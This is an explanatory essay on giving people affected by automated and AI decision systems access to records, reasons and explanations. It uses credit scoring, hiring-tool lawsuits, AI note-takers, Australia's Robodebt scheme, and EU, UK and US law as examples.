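# Letting people affected by AI systems inspect how those systems behave

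## Who is affected by an AI system and who holds its records

Lenders, employers, landlords and public agencies use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, an interview, a flat or a benefit. The organisation that runs such a system usually keeps the records of what it did. The person the decision is about gets a letter, an email or nothing. Inspection by affected people means giving that person a way to see how the system behaved in their case. Proposals vary widely in how much they would let the person see.

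Some of these outcomes are automated decisions, which a system makes about a person without meaningful human involvement. In others, a staff member reads the system's output and then decides. It can be hard to tell the two apart from outside. *Transparency and Accountability*, a textbook chapter on building responsible AI, gives the example of a loan applicant who may not know how much of the decision came from a person, from hand-written rules or from a model that learned its rules from data.

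### From application to decision

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) starts with a woman whose lender turns her down for "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio". Suppose her score was 0.73 and the lender required 0.80, figures Stewart also uses. Each of the several steps between her application and the rejection letter left a record, or should have.

The applicant wrote on the form that she earned 4,000 a month. The lender then fetched her file from a credit bureau, a company that collects people's borrowing histories, and the file listed debt payments of 1,800 a month. Software divided the debt payments by her income and got a debt-to-income ratio of 45%. The form, the bureau's file and the computed ratio are the input data. If 600 of the 1,800 was for a car loan that she had already paid off, the true ratio was 30%. The lender's copy of the file as it stood that day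 matters because the bureau may correct its own file next month, and after that only the lender's copy would show the mistake.

The inputs then went into a model, a program trained on earlier loans to predict which applicants are likely to repay. Developers retrain and replace models, so the same form can get one score in March and another in June. A later reader can use a record of the model version to identify which program produced the score.

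The model gave the woman a score of 0.73, on a scale where higher is better. The lender turned her down because its cut-off was 0.80. The cut-off is not part of the model. Somebody at the lender chose it by weighing the cost of bad loans against the cost of lost customers, and could change it at any time. If the cut-off had been 0.70, she would have got the loan with the same data.

Some lenders also ask a loan officer to review applications that narrowly miss approval. The officer may leave a note, such as "agree, short credit history". Without a note, it is hard to tell later whether the officer considered the case or just clicked through it.

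The applicant holds the letter. The lender and its suppliers hold the rest.

In this example, the software company that built the model is the provider. The lender, which runs the model and acts on its output, is the operator. The EU's AI Act calls this organisation the "deployer" and uses "operator" for a wider group that includes providers and importers. The loan officer who reads the score is a user. The applicant is the affected person, meaning someone whose interests the system's output or action changes, whether or not they use the system.

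### Affected people who are not users

Derek Mobley, a job applicant in the United States, says that he applied for more than 100 positions at companies using Workday's human resources software and that he was rejected for every one. He sued Workday for discrimination in 2023. Mobley entered his details on Workday's application pages, but the disputed screening tools send their results to the employer. One of them, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and shows the employer a result such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

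According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Workday hosts applicants' data, but its contracts with employers forbid it to open applicants' confidential details except under a court order. Workday confirmed that it can identify the score an applicant received if its customer, the employer, consents.

In the same order, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over, and more than 15,000 people joined the age claim. To belong to the group, each must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that there is no evidence this happened to most of its members. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself a vendor that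 made none of the decisions and says two different companies built the three features in dispute. Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at the nearly 500 that had not.

These are only Workday's arguments, and the judge will not hear them until March 2027. Workday offers the last one as a reason to doubt that its software harmed anyone. If the argument is accurate, it also means that applicants cannot tell from a rejection whether a tool graded their application, and that Workday and several hundred employers hold the records that would settle the question.

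A bystander can have even less contact with the system. Suppose a salesperson switches on an AI note-taker, which records, transcribes and summarises conversations, before a video call with a customer. The salesperson is the user, the salesperson's firm is the operator and the company that supplies the application is the provider. The customer, who joined the call only to talk, is an affected person.

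The customer may not know that an AI note-taker is present. Bussewitz (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, that some meeting software does not make this clear, and that a participant can also bring a separate recording device that nobody else sees. Many of these tools create a voiceprint for each speaker, a profile of the voice that the software uses to label people "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2". Banks use voiceprints to verify customers over the phone, so a leaked one could do real damage.

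One call can therefore leave a recording, a transcript, a summary, a voiceprint and metadata (facts about the meeting, such as its time and who attended). Danielle Kays, a lawyer who represents businesses, warned in Bussewitz's report that metadata can stay with the vendor after someone deletes the content. Ruehr's *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits* describes a lawsuit alleging that a bot from the company Granola joined video calls without the participants' knowledge. The people suing say they did not know there was anything to inspect. Bleicher and Landis's *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026) reports that plaintiffs are still bringing wiretap claims against AI notetakers.

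### Five things "inspect" can mean

People who ask for inspection are often asking for different things. The list below starts with what demands least of the operator.

1. Being told that a system was used. This answers the question "did a machine have any part in this?", and many people cannot answer it now. *Transparency and Accountability* cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62% of Facebook users did not know that the site chose which posts to show them. Some had assumed that friends were leaving them out. The chapter also mentions hiring managers who did not know that a screening tool was discarding applicants for their own vacancies. More than 80% of US employers use AI in hiring, by the surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), yet few applicants have sued. Experts think one cause may be that many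 applicants do not know when an employer uses such software, and another that these cases are complicated to bring.

2. Getting reasons. The question is "why did it come out this way?" The loan applicant did get reasons, which US banks have to give when they decline a loan, with or without AI. The reasons told her roughly where the trouble was. They did not tell her that the lender had arrived at 45%, or that a finished car loan was in the sum.

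3. Seeing one's own record. Now she can ask "did they have the right facts about me, and what did the system make of them?" She sees the 1,800, recognises the car loan and has something to contest the decision with, that is, to challenge it before someone with the power to change it. Job applicants are asking for much the same in a lawsuit against Eightfold, whose software rates a candidate's fit for a job from zero to five. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, the named plaintiffs, allege in their *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that the company collects information about applicants that is often inaccurate. As Kulp (2026), in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool*, explains, they say that Eightfold broke the law by not letting applicants view that information and correct it. Eightfold rejects the claims and says that it works only with data that candidates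 share or its customers provide. Nobody disputes that it produces the score.

4. Testing the system with changed inputs. The question is "what would have made a difference?" Someone runs the application again with one item altered and everything else left alone. If taking out the car loan lifts the score from 0.73 to 0.82, the error cost her the loan. If the score only reaches 0.75, the error was real but she would have got the same letter. She could also alter something that ought not to matter, such as her first name, and see whether the score moves. None of this works unless the lender still has the model version that scored her and knows the cut-off that applied on the day.

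5. Seeing how the system treats groups. "Does it turn down people like me more often than others?" is a question that no single file can answer. It takes results for a great many people, together with the characteristic at issue, and the operator may never have collected that. In the Workday case the company says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data handed over in the lawsuit does not contain it, as Bot Mutiny reports. The judge had earlier suggested that graduation years could often stand in for age.

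The fifth item gives access to the most data, but it does not include the other four. Stewart gives the example of an audit that finds a "3% disparate impact", meaning a gap of that size between groups' outcomes. An applicant cannot use that figure to show that her own refusal was wrong or to discover the car loan. Conversely, a woman who has her full record and has found no mistake in it still cannot tell whether the lender's model disadvantages women.

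### Agents, and the records they leave

A scoring model takes in data and returns a number for a person or another program to act on, while an AI agent takes actions itself. Somebody gives the agent a goal, and it picks a step, carries it out through other software, receives the result and picks the next step. It might send messages, make bookings or move money.

Suppose a landlord uses an AI agent to handle repairs. A property-management company runs the agent, using a model from an AI developer. A tenant calls the landlord about a leaking ceiling, and the landlord passes the job to the agent. The agent books a plumber, misreads the plumber's reply as saying that the work is finished, cancels the visit and closes the job, so the ceiling keeps leaking. The landlord is the agent's owner, the person on whose behalf it acts. The management company is the operator, the AI developer is the provider,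 and the tenant, who has never dealt with the agent, is the affected person.

This tenant needs to know what the agent did, in what order, and on whose instructions, as there is no score or cut-off to ask about. The answer is split between the management company's files, the plumber's booking system and the landlord's messages. Testing with changed inputs is also harder, because a fair re-run would need the calendar and the messages as they stood at each step. Even when nothing has changed, an agent may take different steps the second time.

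Three kinds of record come up repeatedly in proposals for dealing with this, and they apply to scoring systems too.

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a system received, did and produced. For the leak, it would show the landlord's request at 9.02, the booking at 9.03, the plumber's reply at 11.40 and the cancellation a minute later.

Auditors use the trail as evidence. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards set in advance, and includes access to logs among the conditions that make one possible. The operator normally writes and keeps the trail, so anyone else who reads it has to trust that the operator has not altered it, unless the trail is tamper-evident, meaning that readers can detect any later change.

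A receipt is a signed record of one action or decision that its holder can check later. When the agent cancels the plumber, the tenant might receive a receipt giving the time, the action and the company responsible. Its digital signature would no longer match if anyone edited the text.

A consent record shows what a person agreed to, when, for what purpose and on what terms. The customer on the video call might keep a record that on 4 May she agreed to a transcript for the minutes, provided that no voiceprint was made and the transcript was deleted after thirty days.

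The US state of Illinois already requires some of this for voiceprints. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires written notice and informed consent before anyone collects a voiceprint, and a documented schedule for keeping and destroying it. Chris Pluymers, a lawyer quoted by Bussewitz, said that most companies using AI note-takers have none of this in place.

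## The case for inspection by the people affected

Writers who want affected people to inspect AI systems give four main reasons. Affected people know things about themselves that the operator doesn't, so they catch mistakes it would miss. Operators have little reason to look for harms that don't affect them. Anyone who uses power over a person owes that person a chance to know and answer the case against them. Organisations that keep records on people gain an advantage over them, and access partly corrects this. These reasons often appear together, but they support different kinds of access, and each leaves something unproved.

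Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering benefit payments, is a good case to test them on. The system was simple, and a court and a public inquiry have since established what it did.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australian social security benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Claimants report those earnings to Centrelink, the agency that pays the benefits. The tax office holds a separate figure for their pay over a longer period, often a whole year. From July 2015 to November 2019, the government used an automated system to compare the two and find people it had overpaid. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the system spread the tax office's figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's fortnightly income.

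Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13. The tax office has her income as A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the 26 fortnights.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned | A$2,000 each | Nothing |
| What she told Centrelink | No claim, so no report | Nothing earned |
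| What averaging assumed | A$1,000 each | A$1,000 each |

The system now records her as earning A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she reported no income. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. On earnings of A$1,000, she would have been due only A$100. The system therefore treats A$400 of each payment as overpaid and wrongly calculates that she owes A$5,200 over 13 fortnights. Averaging also halves her recorded income for the months when she had a job, but that does not reduce the debt, because she was not claiming the benefit then.

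Robodebt's income averaging is simple arithmetic, with no machine learning. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) describes Robodebt as little more than an existing data-matching process with the human investigators taken out. Averaging works for someone with the same pay all year. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the inquiry, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that it goes wrong for casual and seasonal workers, and for students, whose academic year does not line up with the tax year.

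When the government matched tax data in the past, staff examined the file, talked to the claimant and, if necessary, required information from the employer. According to extracts from the inquiry's report, reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, the agency began acting on the tax figure without confirming it. Claimants had to supply details that contradicted the figure, or face a debt and possibly a 10% penalty.

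Whiteford told ANU Reporter that he had warned about the mistake in 2017 (*Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*). Carney gives several reasons why it lasted more than two years after that. The government kept the details of the method secret. Some claimants won at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider the whole decision, but the department did not appeal, so the rulings stayed out of public view and other claimants could not learn from them. Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, which would be about 400 out of 794,000. Officials had also devised the scheme to meet savings targets, and they defended it stubbornly.

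In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and a court found the practice unlawful. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. According to a summary of its report, averaging as the government used it "neither produced accurate results nor complied with" the income rules in the Social Security Act. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

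According to the Federal Court, the government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, roughly A$2,000 each. Carney, using the inquiry's figures, gives a wider count of 526,000 people. The government agreed to cancel the debts and refund the money, and in 2021 the court approved a further A$112 million, including legal costs.

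The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists a further A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, and puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The law firm administering the settlement expects to make fixed payments by March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, thirteen years after robodebt began.

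### Facts that the affected person knows

Centrelink had two correct records about the woman in the example: her reports of no earnings and the tax total of A$26,000. But a claimant who earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, and hid it while claiming benefits for the same 13 fortnights, would have left the same two records. Centrelink could not tell the two apart without finding out when the woman's job ended, and she knew the date.

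If Centrelink had shown her "A$1,000" next to a fortnight when she had no job, she would have spotted the error at once, without needing to know how the system reached the figure. The refused loan applicant in the previous section is in the same position, because she knows she has paid off her car.

The argument also applies to systems that use machine learning. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that scores people on 500 items, including the websites they visit, the food they buy and the music they play. The lender's file on an applicant called Alice shows fifty visits to a newspaper's website in one day. The lender assumes that her browser kept reloading the page and deletes the item, but Alice may well know whether it did.

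Alice knows her own circumstances, but not how much weight newspaper reading should carry in a prediction about loans. Her knowledge gives her a good reason to see the data on her and any figure the lender has calculated from it, such as a debt-to-income ratio or an averaged wage. It gives her no special reason to see the model, because she is no better placed than any other member of the public to judge whether it works. The Royal Commission made a similar division when it recommended a plain-language explanation and a clear path to review for the people affected, and wanted the government to open business rules and algorithms to independent experts.

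Affected people may also know a fact without being able to prove it. Robodebt covered income from as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and someone asked in 2016 about a casual job in 2010 may have no payslips left. The employer might have them, and the agency had the power to ask for them. So sometimes several people have the missing fact, and the affected person is not the one best able to document it.

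A further weakness, which supporters of access mention less, is that people have a strong reason to report mistakes that hurt them and hardly any to report mistakes in their favour. If an operator relied only on affected people for corrections, its records would end up skewed in those people's favour. That may be acceptable in a benefits system, but corrections from affected people cannot replace the operator's own checks.

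### Harms that cost the operator nothing

A company will fix or stop using software that picks losing stocks, because the company loses money. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), a law article about automated decisions by US government agencies, Citron doubts that faulty public systems are fixed or abandoned in the same way. One of Citron's examples is the "No Fly" programme, which matched airline passengers against a list of suspected terrorists. Officials might well study and repair the system if it missed a terrorist, but they would probably leave it unchanged if it flagged a four-year-old child. An agency that corrects only the first kind of error makes its system more one-sided over time.

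With Robodebt the incentive was worse, because false debts brought in money. Having people check each debt would also have used up much of the savings the scheme was meant to make. Carney, citing the inquiry, reports that the system raised 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated in a year.

Affected people have a reason to look for errors that the agency has no wish to find. A claimant with a false debt of A$5,200 wants to find the mistake so that she doesn't have to pay, and if she can see the figures, she can check them.

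This is a good argument for inspection by someone other than the operator, but it does not show that the inspector has to be the affected person. Regulators and auditors, considered in a later section, could do the job with more skill. The argument also depends on who pays for mistakes, which a legislature can change. If the law had required the department to pay compensation for each false debt within a month, the department would have had a reason to check its calculations in 2015, but the bill of more than A$2.4 billion came too late to give it one.

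Errors can also hurt the operator. A lender that turns away a reliable borrower loses the interest she would have paid, but it has no easy way to discover the mistake because it cannot observe repayment of a loan it never made. Inspection by the applicant would therefore benefit them both.

Affected people will miss some harms as well. Someone who loses A$10 to a faulty calculation is unlikely to spend an evening investigating it, even if the same fault has cost a million others A$10 each.

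### The chance to answer the case

The argument from fair procedure applies even when the government has made no mistake. The Robodebt class action covered about 648,000 people. About 202,000 of them either had debts that the agency had worked out from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence, or had not paid more than they owed, and the judge thought their claims would probably fail. Catching errors does little for a person who really owes the money, but fair procedure would still require the government to tell her what it accuses her of, and on what evidence, before it takes anything.

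In the United States this idea has constitutional force. The government may not take a person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, which usually means notice and a hearing. Citron explains that a proper notice states what the agency is deciding, what evidence it has and how it makes the decision. At the hearing, the person can reply.

Citron found that California's benefits software had ended people's payments without warning, and that Colorado's and Texas's kept no audit trail of the facts and rules behind each step. Suppose that Colorado's system stopped someone's food stamps. A caseworker might have entered a wrong fact, or a programmer might have turned the law into code incorrectly, and without a trail nobody could tell which. Errors of the second kind did happen. Colorado's software asked caseworkers whether homeless applicants were "beggars", a question that appeared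 in no federal or state policy.

A hearing may not correct this, because the official in charge may assume that the computer is right, a tendency Citron calls automation bias. Citron's proposed remedies include audit trails, training hearing officers about the bias, and requiring them to explain in detail how far they relied on the computer's result. Citron would also have vendors publish the source code of government systems, except for programmes such as "No Fly" where publication might endanger the public.

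Under the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, courts decide how much procedure a person gets by weighing what the person stands to lose, how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, and what it would cost the government. Citron's main objection is that courts apply this test one case at a time. Suppose an expert would charge US$50,000 to find out why a program cut off one family's US$2,000 in benefits. A court looking at that family alone would refuse to order the work. But if the same fault has hit 5,000 families, correcting it is worth up to US$10 million, and a programmer only has to correct it once. The cost of ordinary hearings recurs in every case, but with software most of the cost comes at the start, while the benefit keeps growing.

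That point about money is persuasive, but it less clearly supports a right for each individual, since one expert investigation would be enough for all 5,000 families.

Psychological research also supports fair procedure on more practical grounds. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on Tom Tyler's work on procedural justice, which found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavourable ones, when the authority explains itself in terms they can follow and treats them neutrally and respectfully. An operator might therefore allow inspection out of self-interest, because people who understand a decision are less likely to fight it.

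But people's acceptance of a decision is a poor measure of whether it was right. A courteous letter that explained income averaging in plain English might have persuaded more Australians to pay debts they did not owe. Tyler's findings support giving people explanations and a hearing. The case for also giving them the evidence has to rest on the moral claim that they are owed a real chance to reply.

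### Whether private firms owe the same

The constitutional right binds governments, and the moral argument is also strongest against them. A government can take people's money by force, and they cannot choose another one. A householder who hires one builder over another doesn't owe the rejected builder reasons or a hearing, and it is not clear why a bank or an employer should be different. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wants due process for everyone subject to automated decisions, but its *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) sets "a very high bar" for government use in particular.

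One argument for inspection is that some firms have power much like a government's. Abiri cites the philosopher Seth Lazar, who uses the term "automatic authorities" for systems that largely determine what people may know and have, and what their options will be. Lazar argues that whoever designs and runs such a system owes the people subject to it enough explanation to judge whether its power over them is legitimate.

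The argument from power is stronger when people cannot easily avoid a system, so it applies more readily to a dominant platform or a widely used score than to a small firm with many competitors. A loan applicant can try a second lender if it judges her independently, but this helps her much less if both lenders buy the same score. Job applicants face the same problem if hundreds of employers screen them with one company's software, as Derek Mobley alleges in the Workday case. Abiri adds that good procedure, such as an appeals board, can make a powerful company's decisions less arbitrary but cannot justify its authority to make them.

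Citron and Pasquale argue in *The Scored Society* (2014) that scoring systems can harm people by turning biased or arbitrary data into a number that marks them as bad risks. They therefore argue that people should be able to challenge decisions based on scores that misjudge them, and that regulators should be able to test the systems.

Pasquale's later book makes a case for access that doesn't depend on comparing firms with governments. Laws already forbid companies to use data about people in certain ways, such as to discriminate. Someone who suspects a breach can hardly show it without seeing the data and something of how the company used it, so access is a way to enforce duties that firms already have.

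This last argument is probably the most useful against an ordinary company, because the company cannot reply that it is not a government. But it justifies less access, only as much as a person needs to check for inaccurate, illegal or discriminatory use. It gives her no grounds to inspect conduct that is unhelpful or harsh but breaks no rule.

### The imbalance between people and record keepers

The argument about imbalance is older than the others in this field, and it was meant to apply to companies from the start. In 1972 the US government asked a committee of officials, executives, academics and others to study computer records about people. Most members felt no great urgency at first, but they changed their minds after hearing more than 100 witnesses. *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, their 1973 report for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, concluded that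 computers were making it easier for organisations' records to affect people than for people to affect the records.

The committee saw nothing wrong in a person giving up some privacy for a benefit, but thought that both sides should help to set the terms. It proposed a legal code, with criminal penalties and civil remedies, built on five principles:

- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret.
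- People must have a way to find out what a record says about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop information they gave for one purpose from being used for another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend records about themselves.
- Organisations must make sure that the data is reliable for its intended use, and take precautions against misuse.

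The second and fourth principles would have let the woman with the false debt see the A$1,000 figure and have it changed. Even the first principle is still only partly in force in Australia. From 10 December 2026, organisations there must state in their privacy policies that they use computer programs for decisions that significantly affect people. Carney reads this requirement as not obliging them to disclose how the programs work.

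Justice Murphy, who approved the 2021 Robodebt settlement, described a "profound asymmetry in resources, capacity and information" between claimants and the government. The judge concluded that the government should have made sure of its legal basis before it demanded any money, not that claimants should have had better access to records. An imbalance can be a reason to put heavier duties on the stronger side, as the committee's own fifth principle does.

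Access also deals with only one part of the asymmetry. A claimant who can read her file still has less money, fewer lawyers and less time than the department. Carney describes research on "administrative burden", the work people have to do to learn about a public service, comply with its rules and correct its errors. That burden falls hardest on people with the least money and experience dealing with officials. If inspection depends on each person asking for a file, reading it and writing back, those people are the least likely to use it.

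## The view that reasons on request are enough

Under the least demanding proposal, the operator keeps the files but explains the system's decision in plain language to any affected person who asks. Three clear sentences may be more useful than the whole file to someone with no lawyer and little free time.

### The case for reasons

A woman whose lender has just turned her down probably wants to know why, and what she could do about it. The lender could tell her that her debt payments are too high for her income, and that she would have qualified if they were 480 a month lower.

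Researchers call the second kind of help recourse. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes it as forward-looking, because the person takes the rules as they are and learns how to get a better result next time. In one example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her to the interview stage, so she can look for one. The paper cites two philosophical arguments for recourse. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano hold that people cannot plan their lives unless they understand the institutions around them well enough to reach their goals by more than luck. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien say that recourse gives people real options, provided they can act on the advice, so telling someone to be younger would not count.

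Reasons are also easy to produce. An operator can find out what would have changed a result by running the model again with different inputs, which works for any model and doesn't reveal the code. People also don't need to know statistics to understand the answer. Huang and Grote point to research suggesting that children learn to think about how things might have gone differently between the ages of five and twelve.

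Some philosophers think that the law should not require much more than reasons on request. According to Huang and Grote, these philosophers object that wider demands for transparency hold software to a standard that service companies, public agencies and even scientists do not meet. A bank does not give a rejected applicant a full record of the loan officer's thinking. If the law required such a record only when software decides, banks might go back to loan officers even where the software made fewer mistakes. Experts can judge whether the model is reliable from its results over many cases, and the bank can give the applicant the reasons that are useful to her.

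Explanations may change how people respond to unfavourable decisions. According to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers at University College Dublin found that when people were told how the AI worked, they trusted unfavourable rulings more and were less likely to want to appeal. A court might welcome fewer appeals, but this finding, like Tyler's on fair procedure, does not show that the rulings were correct.

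### The right to reasons in EU law

A French law of 1978 barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing, and a 1995 EU directive extended the idea more generally. The current rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out how Article 22 of the GDPR works. It covers decisions a system makes on its own that have a legal effect on someone, such as refusing a benefit, or a similarly serious effect, such as refusing online credit. An organisation may make these decisions only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the result. Article 22 still applies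 if a clerk approves every score, because EU regulators' guidance requires human involvement to be more than "a token review". The guidance also treats Article 22 as a ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, but the European Commission has since tried to change that reading.

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people ask an organisation what data it holds on them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions about them, and get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences.

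For years, scholars disagreed about whether that phrase meant a general description, such as "we consider income, debts and credit history", or an account of one person's result, such as "your debts counted most against you". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two opposing papers from 2017, in which Goodman and Flaxman found a right to explanation in the GDPR and Wachter and colleagues did not. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have largely ended the argument.

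The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. Bureaus produce scores and lenders make the loan decisions, so a bureau could say it had decided nothing, while the lender might not know how the bureau had calculated the score. The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so the bureau has to comply with Article 22.

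SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the second case, in which an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in the court papers as CK, a phone contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her credit standing too low. Dun & Bradstreet Austria had made the assessment, and CK asked how it had done so. An Austrian court found that the company had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it couldn't. A court in Vienna then asked the Court of Justice what such a company has to hand over.

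The Court ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, that such a company has to set out "the procedure and principles actually applied". CK should be able to tell from this which of her data went into the score and how the company used it. The explanation has to be good enough for her to challenge the decision.

The GDPR requires information to be concise, easy to understand and in plain language, so a company does not meet this duty by handing over the formula or describing every step in the calculation. A formula with several hundred weights may be complete, but CK could not have worked out from it which items had counted against her. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person to what extent a change in her data would have changed the result.

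Companies often reply that the answer is a trade secret. Under the Court's ruling, a company that thinks an answer would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. National law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling on 28 May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper answer.

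The GDPR right still applies only to decisions that a system makes alone. Since 20 November 2026, a newer EU directive on consumer credit has covered cases where automated processing of personal data played some part in judging whether a borrower can repay. The borrower can ask for a clear explanation and for human intervention, give her view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

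Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions in which a human takes part. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a system that the Act lists as high-risk, such as one used for recruitment, creditworthiness or the pricing of life and health insurance. If the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A recruiter who rejects a candidate after reading her low score could owe her an explanation under Article 86, even if Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply.

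Article 86 has large exceptions. It does not cover systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, or uses exempted by other EU or national law. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that credit scoring therefore falls under the consumer credit directive. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) criticises Article 86 as weak on enforcement. The start date for the Act's main rules on hiring systems has moved from August 2026 to December 2027, as The AI Downside's *AI Is Screening Your CV — and It Has a Bias Problem* (2026) reports.

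### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 in the British version. Organisations may now make significant automated decisions that fall outside the three EU exceptions, unless those decisions use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and have a human intervene if she asks.

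The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, considers vague notices insufficient. Its *Transparency and safeguards* gives the example of an employer whose privacy policy says that screening "may be automated", which does not tell candidates which tools the employer uses, how they work or what part they play in the decision. A right to reasons on request is also little use to people who don't know that AI is affecting them, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of the UK Parliament, warns that people often don't know this.

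US law has no general right to reasons for an AI system's decisions. The longest-standing duty to give reasons is in credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B rules, a lender that refuses an application must give specific reasons in an "adverse action" notice. It cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low.

California's privacy regulator has written rules that go beyond credit. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions will have to tell people beforehand. If a person asks, the business will also have to explain the system's logic and what it produced about them.

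California has also passed SB 947, which restricts the decision itself. From 1 July 2027, an employer may not discipline or fire someone solely because of an automated system's output. If the output is the main reason, a human must corroborate it first. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) suggests that the law may change little if the human checks the output against the system's own figures.

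Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, also takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer rights in Act concerning the use of automated decision-making technology*, the law lets people request their personal data and have factual errors corrected. The state is still writing the detailed rules, and one dispute is over how specific the reasons must be. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, the researcher Kerry Thornhill describes a comment filed on the draft rules in October 2026. Thornhill argues that telling a job applicant the employer considered "employment information" gives the applicant nothing to investigate. If the applicant learns instead that the real reason was that the system had recorded four months of relevant experience and the employer wanted twelve, they can argue that the record is wrong, that the employer misapplied its own requirement,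 or that months of experience are a poor guide to the job.

Thornhill also separates the factors behind a system's output from the employer's reasons for acting on it. A tool may rate someone "low" because of a gap in her work history, but the employer still chose to reject everyone rated "low". An explanation that covers only the tool leaves out that choice. Colorado has not adopted these proposals.

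### How software produces reasons

Operators mostly use two kinds of explanation. A feature attribution assigns each fact that went into a result a share of the responsibility for it. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to those facts that would have produced a different result.

The refused loan applicant scored 0.73 and needed 0.80. Suppose her lender's model is a simple formula with three items and gives the average applicant a score of 0.84. For each item, the attribution multiplies the difference between her value and the average applicant's by the item's weight in the formula.

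| | Applicant | Average | Weight in the formula | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | 30% | −0.006 per percentage point | −0.09 |
| Credit history | 2 years | 8 years | +0.01 per year | −0.06 |
| Monthly income | 4,000 | 3,600 | +0.01 per 100 | +0.04 |

The effects add up to −0.11, which takes her from 0.84 to 0.73. If the lender lists only the two negative effects and leaves out the numbers, it gets the wording of her letter, "insufficient credit history and high debt-to-income ratio".

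Many models are too complicated to read this way. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the application, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula approximates the model only for cases close to hers. Another method, SHAP, measures how much the score changes when each fact is added, and averages this over every possible order of adding the facts.

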